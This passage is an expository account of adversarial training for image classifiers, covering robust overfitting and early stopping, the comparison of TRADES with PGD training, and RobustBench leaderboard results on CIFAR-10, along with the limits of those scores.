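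Early stopping also changes how one should compare algorithms. TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy, had seemed substantially better than PGD training, with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues obtained 42.3% from plain PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack, by choosing the best point in the run. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

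Stability bounds predict part of this pattern, because they allow the gap between training and test loss to grow with the number of steps. But the bounds are also proportional to the step size, so the gap should grow more slowly after the learning rate falls. In these experiments, overfitting began at that point. Model size does not explain the overfitting either. Wider networks eventually had lower robust test error, but at every width the final error was still much higher than the best error.

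A smaller convergence tolerance ε is not always worth the extra computation. On CIFAR-10, the later part of training brought the weights closer to the optimum of the training objective but made the network fail on another 8% of attacked test images.

### Current benchmark results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares robust image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes AutoPGD and Square Attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at r = 8/255, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The 70.69% model dates from 2023 and is no longer the best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it fifth and WideResNet-94-16, a wide residual network, first. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under a weaker test, PGD with 20 steps.

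This robustness reduces clean accuracy. Among the models in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust accuracy at the same radius ranges from 27% to 64% and clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. Their clean accuracy was substantially lower than that of ordinary networks, even those with the same architecture.

A leaderboard score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it measures accuracy against particular attacks. The model at 43.21% comes from Wong and colleagues, whose best single-step network had scored 46.06% under their own PGD test. Networks this large can't be verified exactly, so nobody knows how much further an exact attack would lower the leading scores. Leaderboard scores also don't show whether training reached a stationary point of Φ or whether the same recipe would work on another data set.
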